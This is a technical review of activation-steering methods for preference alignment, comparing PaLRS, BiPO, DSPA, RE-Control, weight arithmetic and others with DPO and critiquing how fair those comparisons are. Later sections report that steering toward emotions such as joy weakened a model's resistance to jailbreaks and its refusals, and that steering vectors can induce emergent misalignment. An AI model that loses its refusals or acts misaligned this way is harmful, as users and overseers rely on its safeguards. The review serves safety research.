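La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, proposed PaLRS, which involves no training and only 100 preference pairs. The pairs contain better and worse answers to maths or programming questions. PaLRS runs each answer through the model without its question and records the residual stream at the fixed tokens that the chat template places after the text. For each of these positions, and for layers between 30% and 90% of the way up the network, it computes:

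r = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation for preferred answers and μ⁻ is the average for non-preferred ones. If m is the average of μ⁺ over all the recorded positions in a layer, PaLRS selects the position and layer with the largest |r · m|. It then stretches r to the length of m and adds a multiple of the result to every token's activation at that layer:

r̂ = r × |m| / |r|

steered activation = h + α × r̂

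Suppose there is only one position, with μ⁺ = (3, 4) and μ⁻ = (2.5, 4). Then r is (0.5, 0) and m has a length of 5, so r̂ is (5, 0). An α of 0.2 adds (1, 0), which is twice the measured difference. An α of 1 adds a vector as long as the average activation, which La Cava and Tagarelli found too strong for all five models they tested.

The selection rule depends little on preference. The average m contains everything that good answers share with other text, and activations tend to grow with depth, so the rule favours late layers. All ten vectors used for the main results come from layers between 72% and 88% of the way through the model.

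La Cava and Tagarelli tested the vectors on GSM8K and on HumanEval, which asks a model to write short Python functions and runs them against tests. The scores are the proportion of problems solved:

| Model | GSM8K: unsteered | GSM8K: maths vector | HumanEval: unsteered | HumanEval: code vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
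| Llama 8B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

In one GSM8K question, two people are 16 years apart and the younger is 40. Llama 1B took 16 to be the other person's age and gave their average age as 28. With the maths vector, it worked out that the older person is 56 and gave the right answer, 48.

Scores rise by an average of about 7 percentage points on each benchmark, but some of this gain may come from picking the best settings. La Cava and Tagarelli searched over random seeds, token positions, layers and strengths, and they do not name a separate set of questions for choosing among them. The GSM8K scores come from a condensed test of 100 questions. If steering changed 15 of those results at random, with equal chances of gaining or losing a point, the score would vary by about 4 points from one setting to the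 next, and the best of 20 settings would typically beat the unsteered model by about 7. The vectors also may not be very specific, since OLMo's GSM8K score rose to 0.78 with the code vector, slightly more than with the maths vector.

In the first version of the paper, La Cava and Tagarelli trained DPO on the same 100 pairs. PaLRS outperformed DPO with every model on both benchmarks, with an average relative lead of 10% on GSM8K. Preparing PaLRS for Llama 3B took 31 seconds, compared with 300 for DPO. Using so few pairs favours PaLRS, because an average can become stable after relatively few examples, while DPO learns through many small updates.

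The revised version also gives DPO and SimPO 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, and *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* summarises the PaLRS results as competitive with or better than both. But the settings still allow little DPO training. They imply about 10 updates with 100 pairs, 16 with 1,000 and 39 with 10,000, so the number of updates grows far less than the amount of data. Roughly half or more of these updates occur during warm-up, while the learning rate is still rising towards a peak below 0.000001.

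### BiPO and its successors: learning the vector

An average difference describes how activations differ between two sets of responses, but adding it to a model may not make the better responses more likely. Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains a vector, v, by its effect on the output probabilities. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, write its loss as:

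loss = −log σ(s × β × [log-ratio of preferred response − log-ratio of non-preferred response])

The number s is chosen at random to be +1 or −1. Each log-ratio compares a response's probability when s × v is added to the model's activations with its probability when nothing is added. When s is +1, this is the DPO loss, with the steered model in place of the trained one and the unsteered model as the reference. When s is −1, the vector is subtracted, and the loss is lower when the model favours the non-preferred response.

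With β = 0.1, if adding v gives log-ratios of +3 for the preferred response and −2 for the non-preferred one, the loss is 0.47, as in DPO. If subtracting v gives −1 and +1, the gap is −2. Multiplying the gap by s = −1 makes it +2, and the loss is 0.60. Training in both directions produces one vector that strengthens a behaviour when added and weakens it when subtracted. In Llama-2-7B, BiPO trains only 4,096 numbers.

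Later methods changed the loss or the space in which the vector lives. According to Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, a 2025 method called RePS keeps both directions but removes the reference model from the loss. Their own method, YaPO, learns the vector in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder:

steered activation = decode(ReLU(encode(h) + s × λ × v)) + [h − decode(encode(h))]

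ReLU sets negative features to zero, λ is the steering strength, and the term in brackets adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. If v is zero, the activation is unchanged. Bounhar and colleagues describe YaPO as reference-free, but their published loss divides by the unsteered model's probabilities.

The tests used Gemma-2-2B and questions about everyday customs in countries that share a language. On multiple-choice questions for Brazil, Mozambique and Portugal, average accuracy was 24.1% without steering, 28.9% with BiPO and 41.7% with YaPO. Contrastive activation addition, which only averages activation differences, reached 41.0%, so learning a vector is not always better than averaging one. BiPO may have needed longer training, since its loss was still above 0.3 after 600 steps, while YaPO's fell below 0.1 within 150.

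Doan and colleagues kept BiPO's original space but tried to steer along fewer of its dimensions. Their method, CAS-BiPO, multiplies each number in v by a learned mask value between 0 and 1. After training, it sets small mask values to 0 and the others to 1. With 10% to 30% of the numbers left, it kept at least 97% of BiPO's effect on power-seeking, wealth-seeking and hallucination. BiPO was better at blocking jailbreaks. At a strength of 2, no jailbreaks succeeded against BiPO, whereas the paper reports success rates of 2% to 10% against CAS-BiPO.

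The small loss in performance suggests that much of a learned vector is unnecessary. It is less clear that training finds the necessary part. As printed, the penalty for a large mask includes the factor s, so the penalty's sign flips at random and it averages to zero. If the code follows the formula, the sparsity may come mainly from the final cut-off.

Bounhar et al. and Doan et al. compare their methods mainly with other steering methods, so their results show improvement over BiPO but not whether either method could replace DPO.

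### RE-Control and Pref-CTRL: following a value function

BiPO adds the same vector at every token. RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes a new change each time. It first trains a small network, the value function V, to predict a reward model's score for the finished response from a hidden state partway through it. During generation, it repeatedly moves the hidden state in the direction that raises the predicted score:

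new change = old change + step size × gradient of V at (hidden state + old change)

If the gradient for one number in the hidden state stayed at 0.02, 100 steps of size 0.5 would raise that number by 1. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) used the same number and size of steps in most of its tests.

RE-Control's value function learns from scores for individual responses and ignores which response people preferred. Ashrafi and colleagues added two terms to its training, both based on the value at the end of a response:

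margin loss = −log σ(V(preferred) − V(non-preferred))

regulariser = (V(generated) − V(preferred))²

The margin loss is the one used for reward models. If the values are 1.2 for the preferred response, 0.7 for the non-preferred one and 0.9 for one the model generated, the margin loss is 0.47 and the regulariser is 0.09. The regulariser discourages extreme values, but it also pulls the value of a generated response towards that of the preferred one, even when the generated one is clearly worse.

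Three language models judged 1,000 responses from each method against the responses people had preferred. One dataset, SHP, pairs comments from Reddit, and the other is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations (HH). Averaged over the three judges, the win rates were:

| Data and model | DPO | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 66.3% | 62.3% | 65.7% |
| SHP, Hermes-3-8B | 76.1% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
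| HH, Vicuna-7B | 85.1% | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| HH, Hermes-3-8B | 80.4% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Pref-CTRL beats RE-Control in all 12 comparisons, counting each judge separately, by 0.2 to 6.7 points. Preference pairs evidently help the value function, though often only slightly. DPO, which Ashrafi and colleagues trained with LoRA, beats Pref-CTRL in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so their conclusion that Pref-CTRL "matches" DPO is generous.

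Pref-CTRL's responses got higher average rewards than DPO's on the HH data, but those rewards come from UltraRM, the same reward model that supplied scores for training the value function. RE-Control and Pref-CTRL also use information from UltraRM that DPO never receives, so the experiment does not isolate how much each method learns from the preference pairs.

### DSPA: choosing features for each prompt

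DSPA, the method that Wedgwood and colleagues compared with RAHF-SCIT, also adapts to the context, but without a value function. It uses two sparse autoencoders, one in an early-to-middle layer to describe the prompt and one in a later layer to change the response. The procedure is:

1. For each preference pair, find the early-layer features that are unusually common in the prompt.
2. For each late-layer feature, subtract the share of tokens that activate it in the non-preferred response from the share in the preferred one.
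3. Average these differences over the dataset, separately for each combination of a prompt feature and a response feature.
4. For a new prompt, take its 32 most common features and use the stored averages to find the 16 late-layer features most strongly linked to non-preferred responses.
5. While the model writes, weaken whichever of those 16 features are active at the current token.

If a feature is active on 10% of the tokens in preferred responses and 30% of those in non-preferred ones, its difference is −0.2, which makes it a candidate for weakening. DSPA subtracts 0.2 times the strongest feature's activation from each selected feature. If that activation is 10, DSPA subtracts 2, so a selected feature at 5 drops to 3 and one at 1.5 drops to 0.

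Wedgwood and colleagues gave DSPA and DPO the same pairs, first 250 and then the full set of about 61,000. The MT-Bench scores show how much each method gains from more data:

| Model | DSPA, 250 pairs | DPO, 250 pairs | DSPA, all pairs | DPO, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.95 | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.82 | 4.10 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.69 | 4.34 | 4.86 | 5.52 |

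With 250 pairs, DSPA scores higher than DPO on all three models. With the full dataset, their scores are nearly the same on the Gemma models, but DPO scores much higher on Qwen. The extra data raises DPO's score on Qwen by 1.18 and DSPA's by only 0.17. DSPA uses the pairs only to estimate averages for a fixed editing rule, so more pairs make the estimates more precise but cannot make the rule more flexible.

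The AlpacaEval results for Qwen are similar, with DPO ahead of DSPA by 24.6 to 17.8 with all the data. DSPA leads by 19.3 to 15.8 on the smaller Gemma model and by 20.0 to 17.4 on the larger one. But the larger Gemma model scored 21.1 before either method was applied, so both methods lowered its score, DSPA by less. A prompt asking for good answers raised it to 22.5.

DSPA takes much less compute to prepare. DPO on Qwen took nearly 12 hours on four GPUs, while DSPA took about a fifteenth of that time on one. But DSPA only works with models that have suitable autoencoders. Wedgwood and colleagues fine-tuned their autoencoders for the Gemma models. On the larger Gemma model, this raised the MT-Bench score from 3.04 to 3.48 in a test with a different judge.

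Many of DSPA's changes affect conversational manner. Wedgwood and colleagues had a language model sort the 50 features that DSPA most tends to weaken. It placed 34 in a category for managing the conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, and only 5 in the category for content. In a random sample of 50 features, it placed 15 in the conversation category and 18 in the content category. Ferrao and colleagues also found an emphasis on style, although their adapter relied more on formatting. DSPA's AlpacaEval answers on the Gemma models were slightly shorter than the base model's, so longer answers do not explain the gains.

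### Direct Hidden-State Alignment: finding the components that matter

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, released in September 2026, first measures how each component of a model, such as the attention part of one layer, affects a preference. It replaces the component's output with zeros and computes:

effect = preference score with the component − preference score without it

A component with a positive effect supports the preferred behaviour, and one with a negative effect opposes it. In one task, a model has to answer from a supplied text even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, the text names Kering as the owner of Arsenal football club, and Llama-3-8B answers "Kering". Attention in layer 30 raises this answer's advantage over the answer learned in training by 1.8, measured in token scores before softmax, while attention in layer 1 lowers it by 6.8.

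Such conflicts were common in this task. Of 300 inputs, 283 had at least one layer with an effect above 0.5 and another with an effect below −0.5. In a task about writing positive film reviews, only 28 of 300 had clear effects in both directions, though the units and threshold were different. Some negative effects may come from disruption rather than real opposition, because an output of zero is unusual, especially in an early layer.

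DPO changed the layers' effects by an average of 1.00, and the average effect changed sign in 8 of the 32 layers. But 11 layers still pushed the model away from the preferred answer on average, 8 of them with a 95% interval entirely below zero. A model can therefore favour the preferred answer after DPO even though some layers still push it toward the rejected one, which leaves something for steering to correct.

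The alignment method uses these measurements to choose up to eight attention heads. It then trains a small change to each head's output, either a constant vector or a low-rank matrix, using a loss of the same form as DPO's. In Llama-3-8B, eight heads with 128 numbers each make 1,024 trained parameters. The smallest version, with four heads in GPT-2-large, has 256 parameters, and the largest, in GPT-J, has 16,384.

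One variant applies the change at every token, and the other applies it only while the model processes the prompt. The results below are percentages. The summarization scores measure how often a language model preferred the output to a human-written summary.

| Test | Before | DPO | BiPO | Every token | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: output contains the answer | 59.4 | 88.9 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 82.5 |
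| Llama-3-8B: output is exactly the answer | 3.7 | 44.0 | 70.8 | 0.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2-7B: output contains the answer | 39.3 | 79.3 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2-7B: output is exactly the answer | 0.2 | 3.9 | 75.2 | 16.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-J: summaries | 44.4 | 62.1 | 51.9 | 61.7 | 52.8 |
| LION-Llama-3-8B: summaries | 71.4 | 84.7 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 82.8 |

The score of zero on exact answers understates performance because it rejects correct answers that include extra detail. When the expected answer was "Jane Conrad", one output gave that name but added that she was a social worker and activist. The looser measure can overstate performance because it counts an output as correct even if it mentions the answer only to deny it.

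On summaries, the better variant comes within 0.4 points of DPO for GPT-J and 1.9 points for LION, and the 95% intervals for both differences include zero. However, the better variant differs between the two models, and choosing it after seeing the test scores overstates the method's performance. BiPO, which uses a single vector, does better than both variants on three of the four measures for answers but worse than DPO on both sets of summaries.

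On film reviews, the 256-parameter version matched DPO's sentiment score with a slightly smaller change in the model's token probabilities (a divergence of about 0.017 versus 0.018). Adding the trained steering change to the DPO-trained GPT-J raised its summary score from 62.1% to 68.6%, a gain well outside sampling error, but the gain for LION was less than a point.

Choosing heads by their causal effects worked better than choosing them at random in all four tests on answers and summaries. But on the answer task with Llama-3-8B, heads chosen by the accuracy of a linear probe did better, giving 85.6% compared with 78.6% for heads chosen by causal effect.

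*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* states that it did not match data or compute between steering and DPO. It used DPO models that other groups had released, which may have been trained on different preference data. The steering methods trained on between 240 pairs (for answers) and 8,192 pairs (for summaries). For summaries, the paper also trained 16 heads and kept eight after a human review of their output on 40 posts. The final parameter count does not include this search, and DPO had no equivalent selection step.

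### Steering and DPO on the same pairs

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, November 2026) offers a closer comparison. Poole and Jahanbakhsh wanted a model's advice to reflect what each user cares about. They built the profiles from a questionnaire on 19 values, such as achievement, security and concern for others, which they gave to a representative US sample. For each request, the system multiplies the user's score for each value by that value's relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1) and selects the two values with the highest products. For example, if a user asks about a job offer, a security score of 0.8 with a relevance of 1 gives 0.8, which ranks above an achievement score of 1.5 with a relevance of 0.5, which gives 0.75.

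For each value, Poole and Jahanbakhsh paired responses that express it with responses that do not. They used these pairs to compute a steering vector and train a LoRA adapter with DPO. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with 152 profiles and measured the rank correlation between the user's values and the values GPT-4o-mini detected in the advice. GPT-4o scored the advice's logic from 1 to 5. Some versions also received a prompt that named the selected values.

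| Method | Correlation, no values prompt | Logic, no values prompt | Correlation, values prompt | Logic, values prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| DPO | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Without the prompt, steering achieves 83% of DPO's improvement in correlation. DPO leads by about 0.04 with or without the prompt, and it lowers the logic score less. The training data differed, because DPO trained on versions of the responses that Poole and Jahanbakhsh had expanded into full advice. These versions look more like the test text, which may explain part of DPO's small lead.

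The prompt alone does about as well as DPO and better than steering, and it lowers the logic score less than either. Anyone proposing steering as a low-compute substitute for DPO should therefore also compare it with a good prompt. Users may also notice less change than the automatic scores indicate. When people rated the selected values in the advice on a six-point scale, the prompt raised their average rating by only 0.19 points.

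Comparing two methods on the same data is informative only if at least one of them learns from it. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the influence of particular values on models' judgments. They took 594 statements that express values, had a language model write an opposing version of each, and used the pairs for both DPO and steering. They then asked the models to judge personal conflicts described on Reddit and measured how far the probabilities moved towards the judgment expected if the value had less influence.

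| Model | Steering, whole layer | Steering, attention output | DPO | Fine-tuning on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | −0.75 | 0.09 | 1.13 | 5.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.72 | −3.59 | 10.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.41 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 18.50 |

Steering scored higher than DPO on two of the three models, but neither method changed the judgments much. Supervised fine-tuning on numerical ratings of the original statements had a far larger effect. For this task, the form of the training data mattered more than the choice between DPO and steering.

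### How fair were the comparisons?

The PaLRS experiment with 100 pairs shows that giving both methods equal data does not guarantee a fair test. A stronger test would vary the number of pairs from 100 to tens of thousands, train DPO until its score on held-out questions stops improving, and try the same number of settings for each method.

| Method | Preference data | Trained parameters | Result against DPO | Fairness |
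|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLRS | 100 pairs | none | ahead on maths and code with all five models | poor: same pairs, but DPO barely trained |
| BiPO, as tested in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* | pairs for each task | one vector per layer tried | mixed on answers, behind on summaries | poor: data and compute not matched |
| YaPO and CAS-BiPO | pairs for each behaviour | one vector, plus a mask in CAS-BiPO | main comparisons are with other steering methods | no basis for a judgment |
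| RE-Control | responses with reward scores | a three-layer network | behind in 11 of 12 comparisons | limited: uses an extra reward model |
| Pref-CTRL | pairs and reward scores | a three-layer network | behind in 10 of 12 comparisons | limited: uses an extra reward model |
| DSPA | 250 or about 61,000 pairs | none, but needs trained autoencoders | ahead on MT-Bench with 250; with all pairs, level on Gemma and behind on Qwen | fair: same pairs, but little tuning of DPO |
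| Direct Hidden-State Alignment | 240 to 8,192 pairs | 256 to 16,384 | mixed on answers, close on summaries with the better variant | poor: data and compute not matched |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh's value vectors | pairs for each of 19 values | none | slightly behind | good: same source, but longer texts for DPO |
| Nie and colleagues' value vectors | pairs from 594 statements | none | little effect from either method | same source, but little to compare |

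## When does an activation difference fail or do harm?

A method can match DPO's average score and still make some answers worse. Most evidence of such failures comes from fixed steering vectors. RAHF instead trains a LoRA adapter to produce the activation shift, so some of these failures may not apply to it.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that small changes in weights and activations can be nearly equivalent. Trained activation shifts that depended on the input came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters. The two methods still differ because fine-tuning a layer changes only what that layer adds to the residual stream, while steering after the addition changes the whole sum.

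RAHF probably shares any failure caused by where the activations end up, because its adapter is trained to move them there. It may avoid failures caused by adding the same vector to every input, since the adapter computes a new shift for each token.

### Unfamiliar questions and small samples

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested fixed vectors on Llama 3 chat models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They built the vectors from two-option questions about traits such as extraversion, honesty and power-seeking. They ran each question once with each answer's letter appended, took the difference between the two runs' activations at the last token, and averaged these differences over all the questions.

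On held-out questions from the same collection, the vectors made the models choose the intended answer more often at strengths up to about 2 for the smaller model and 6 for the larger one. Beyond that the effect reversed, and at strengths above 10 the models wrote gibberish.

The researchers then used 540 new questions that resembled real requests. Half offered two options and half were open-ended, such as a question about whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. Llama 3 70B scored each answer for the target behaviour and for coherence. Steering made no clear difference with either model.

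The new questions differed from the old ones in format as well as content. A vector built from the letters "A" and "B" may contain little information about how to write a paragraph, so the failure does not show that all activation differences generalise badly. RAHF takes its differences from full responses to varied requests, so it should be less vulnerable to this problem. But its clearest gains came on AlpacaEval, which contains similar requests.

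Hao and colleagues also varied the number of examples behind each vector. The table shows the percentage change in MMLU scores at a strength of 2:

| Examples | 1 | 3 | 13 | 55 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −30.7 | −4.8 | +3.6 | +3.2 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | −60.0 | −17.3 | −9.3 | −7.4 | −8.4 |

They conclude that examples beyond about 80 add little benefit. This probably does not hold for RAHF, which has to teach an adapter many different shifts instead of estimating one average. On Gemma-2-2B, RAHF did much worse with 100 pairs than with 250.

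Hao and colleagues also conclude that steering damages larger models less. On the new questions, the 8B model's coherence fell much faster than the 70B model's as strength increased, but on MMLU the 70B model lost more at every sample size. The same nominal strength may push one model harder than the other, so neither result settles whether size reduces the damage from steering, let alone from RAHF.

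Their last measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. They measured the steered model's perplexity on answers written by the unsteered 8B model. At a strength of 1, it rose for almost every combination of vector and topic. This measure is a better guide to the size of a change than to the damage, although Hao and colleagues treat the rise as harm. The unsteered model assigns high probability to its own answers, so almost any change to the model would raise perplexity on them, even a change that improved its answers. RAHF and DPO would very likely raise it too.

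### Why an average vector can push the wrong way

A vector can also move behaviour the wrong way on familiar inputs. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, cite earlier work in which averaged vectors did this on 30% to 50% of inputs. They suspected that a model is far more sensitive to some directions in its activations than to others.

To find these directions, they chose a first token that signals the intended behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and computed how sharply the loss on that token curves as the steering vector changes. Along a "sharp" direction, a tiny change has a large effect that varies from input to input. Across three models, four behaviours and three layers per model, the largest curvature they estimated was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest.

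Their correction removes the part of the vector that lies along the 15 sharpest directions:

cleaned vector = v − (part of v along the sharp directions)

Suppose v is (3.0, 0.4) and its second component lies along a sharp direction. Removing that component leaves (3.0, 0). The removed part accounts for 1.7% of the squared length, and the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.99. In the experiments, the sharp part was typically 1% to 5%. Vectors with the sharp part removed still did better than the originals in all 25 tests of open-ended writing.

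Azizi and colleagues also steered with the sharp part alone and report that it reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions, on 53% to 100% of inputs. This evidence is weaker because the lowest rate is barely above half and the measure, as printed, compares the target token with its opposite only after steering. If the model already favoured the opposite token, the input could count as a reversal even though steering had helped.

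RAHF could easily have the same problem. The curvature effect grows with the square of the strength, so it is 25 times as large at an alpha of 5 as at an alpha of 1. RAHF's loss also weights all directions equally, so an error of 0.1 along a sharp direction adds no more to the loss than the same error along a harmless one, although it could change the output far more. Researchers could remove the components along sharp directions from RAHF's targets before training the adapter and test whether fewer answers get worse.

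### Why pushing too far breaks a model

The experiments in *Why Steering Works* separate two effects of steering. Preference is the model's tendency towards a concept, and utility is its ability to write a valid answer at all. The researchers measured both with pairs of prewritten answers, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite, with probabilities P₊ and P₋:

preference log-odds = log P₊ − log P₋

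utility log-odds = log [(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

As the strength, m, of steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight changes increased in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, preference rose almost linearly at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest when m was near zero and fell in either direction from there.

Their explanation is that a model's normal activations occupy a limited region, and later layers have learned to process only that region. A steering vector moves activations towards the concept but eventually also out of the region, where later layers handle them less reliably. For positive m, the account is:

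D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)²/L]^(−p)

preference log-odds = (a × m + c) × D(m) + b

D(m) is the reliability of the later layers at steering strength m, and it peaks at m₀. L and p control how quickly it falls, a measures how well the vector lines up with the preference, c reflects the model's starting preference, and b is an offset. The formula for utility has no a × m term, so steering affects utility only by reducing reliability.

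For example, if a and p are 1, L is 25, and the other constants are zero, the preference log-odds are 0.96 at a strength of 1, 2.5 at 5, 2.0 at 10 and 1.2 at 20. Above 5, the loss of reliability outweighs the benefit of added strength. RAHF's AlpacaEval win rates similarly rise and then fall as alpha increases.

The formula fits the preference curves closely, with an R² (the share of variation it explains) above 0.95 in most settings and between 0.83 and 0.99 overall. For utility, R² was at least 0.96. However, the preference formula has nine adjustable constants once negative strengths are included, and many flexible formulas would fit a smooth curve well. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence that the formula describes the curves than that it explains them. The utility measure is also narrow, because it counts only two prewritten answers and falls if the model switches to a different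 but sensible one.

This account probably applies to RAHF, since LoRA adapters produced the same kind of curves as vectors. However, these experiments rescaled a finished adapter, whereas RAHF trains a new one for each alpha, which might let the adapter reach its target with less disruption. But RAHF's loss rewards reaching the target wherever it lies and has no term for fluency.

*Why Steering Works* proposes a training loss, SPLIT, that also protects the model's ability to write:

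loss = λ₊ × L₊ + λ₋ × L₋ + γ × max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

L₊ and L₋ are the ordinary language-modelling losses on the two answers. The first two terms keep both answers probable, and the last widens the gap between them up to a margin, θ. The weights λ and γ balance these two effects. RAHF's final stage could include a language-modelling term in the same way.

### Subtracting weights instead of activations

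Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, also trained two opposite models and subtracted one from the other, but they subtracted the weights. The procedure closely parallels RAHF-Dual:

| Step | Weight arithmetic | RAHF-Dual |
|---|---|---|
| Collect examples | the model's answers under two opposite system prompts | preferred and non-preferred responses from a dataset |
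| Train two models | fine-tune with LoRA, leaving out the system prompts | fine-tune without special instructions |
| Subtract | one model's weight changes from the other's | one model's hidden states from the other's, on the same response |
| Result | one fixed change to the weights | a separate difference for each token and layer |
| Apply | add a multiple of the change to a model's weights | train an adapter to reproduce alpha times the difference |

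In a single linear layer, the two subtractions give the same answer:

W₊h − W₋h = (W₊ − W₋)h

If the weights are 1.3 and 1.1 and the input is 2, the outputs are 2.6 and 2.2. Subtracting the outputs gives 0.4, and so does multiplying the difference in weights by the input. In a full network the two results differ, because each changed layer passes altered activations to the next and the layers between them are not linear.

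Fierro and Roger compared their method, weight steering, with persona vectors, a form of activation steering. On sycophancy tests unlike the training data, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of answers and not just their tone. When they steered models towards "evil", activation steering generalised less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions about ethical behaviour. It also produced more mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer when models reasoned before answering.

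In another test, they trained a model never to refuse school maths problems, then tried to restore its refusals to harmful questions written in the same style. Weight steering restored them, but activation steering with the same refusal data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the original training also generalised surprisingly far.

These results favour weight steering over one kind of activation steering, but Fierro and Roger checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. In one reader's quick replication, weight steering ranked above a carefully written prompt but below eight methods that act on hidden states.

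The weakness of fixed activation vectors may not apply to RAHF-Dual, which also ends with a change to the weights. But weight arithmetic would be a useful baseline for it. RAHF-Dual already trains two models, so one could subtract their weights, add a multiple of the difference to the base model, and skip the activation stage. If the resulting model scored as well as RAHF-Dual's, collecting activation differences would be unnecessary.

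Steering with the difference between two models' activations can also transfer unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering vectors can induce this broader misbehaviour. Its vectors are made by running identical prompts through a base model and a narrowly fine-tuned one, subtracting their hidden states token by token, and averaging the differences. RAHF-Dual performs much the same subtraction. UltraFeedback is a far more benign dataset, but any fault more common in its preferred responses than in its rejected ones would enter the difference, and alpha would multiply it.

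### Side effects on unrelated traits

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) steered models towards emotions and personality traits and then tested other aspects of their behaviour. The table shows some of the emotion results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o judged whether open-ended answers expressed the intended emotion and rated their quality from 1 to 5.

| Method | Intended emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
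|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | not applicable | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector in two middle layers | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Strong vector in all layers | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Steering with the strong vector produces the emotion most reliably but ruins the text, much as the account of steering strength predicts. The fine-tuned models were trained on different datasets, so comparing their rows does not isolate the effect of the training method.

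Steering towards joy made the model easier to jailbreak, less likely to refuse restricted requests, and more biased on several measures. Prompting for joy also weakened its safety. Anger increased toxic language but made the model slightly better at protecting private information, possibly because its answers became shorter. With either emotion, the model was less likely to correct a false claim in a question.

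Changing the model's personality also had side effects. A vector for agreeableness made the model agree with more stereotypes, and supervised fine-tuning towards neuroticism made it less resistant to jailbreaks. With so many traits, methods and tests, some of these changes could be due to chance. The joy result is more convincing because it appeared with two methods.

The fine-tuning result matters most for RAHF because it shows that training a trait into the weights can change other behavior too. Human preferences also cover much more than one emotion. If annotators like cheerful answers, RAHF could make a model more cheerful and perhaps less willing to refuse. Liu and colleagues tested truthfulness and the recognition of toxic statements, but not jailbreaks, privacy or refusals. Testing all of these before and after RAHF training would show whether it has such side effects.

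### Are representation methods better than prompting and fine-tuning?

Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers and counted which method came out ahead in published comparisons:

| Representation methods compared with | Better control | Equal | Worse control | Kept abilities better | Equal | Kept abilities worse |
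|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Wehner and colleagues warn that most of these comparisons, which seem to clearly favor representation methods, come from papers proposing such methods. Researchers tend to tune their own method carefully and are less likely to publish a failure. Eleven unpublished losses would turn representation methods' 18–7 lead over prompting into a tie. The count also gives a tiny lead the same weight as a large one, and it includes BiPO as a representation method despite its DPO-like loss.

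*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many methods on the same tasks and reached a very different result. The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while including a given concept, such as writing a poem that mentions baseball. A language model scores the response from 0 to 2 on inclusion of the concept, instruction-following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA fine-tuning 0.615, and steering with an average activation difference 0.239. Stronger steering also made models worse at following the instruction.

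AxBench is better evidence than a count of papers, because it tests its methods in the same way and its main conclusion does not favour a new method. But a method's score depends partly on how well researchers set it up. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited sparse autoencoders, which had scored poorly on AxBench. They labelled features with the tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Scores rose close to the LoRA result, although prompting still scored higher. Part of the gain may come from selecting features that were easier to steer. They still describe the technique as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

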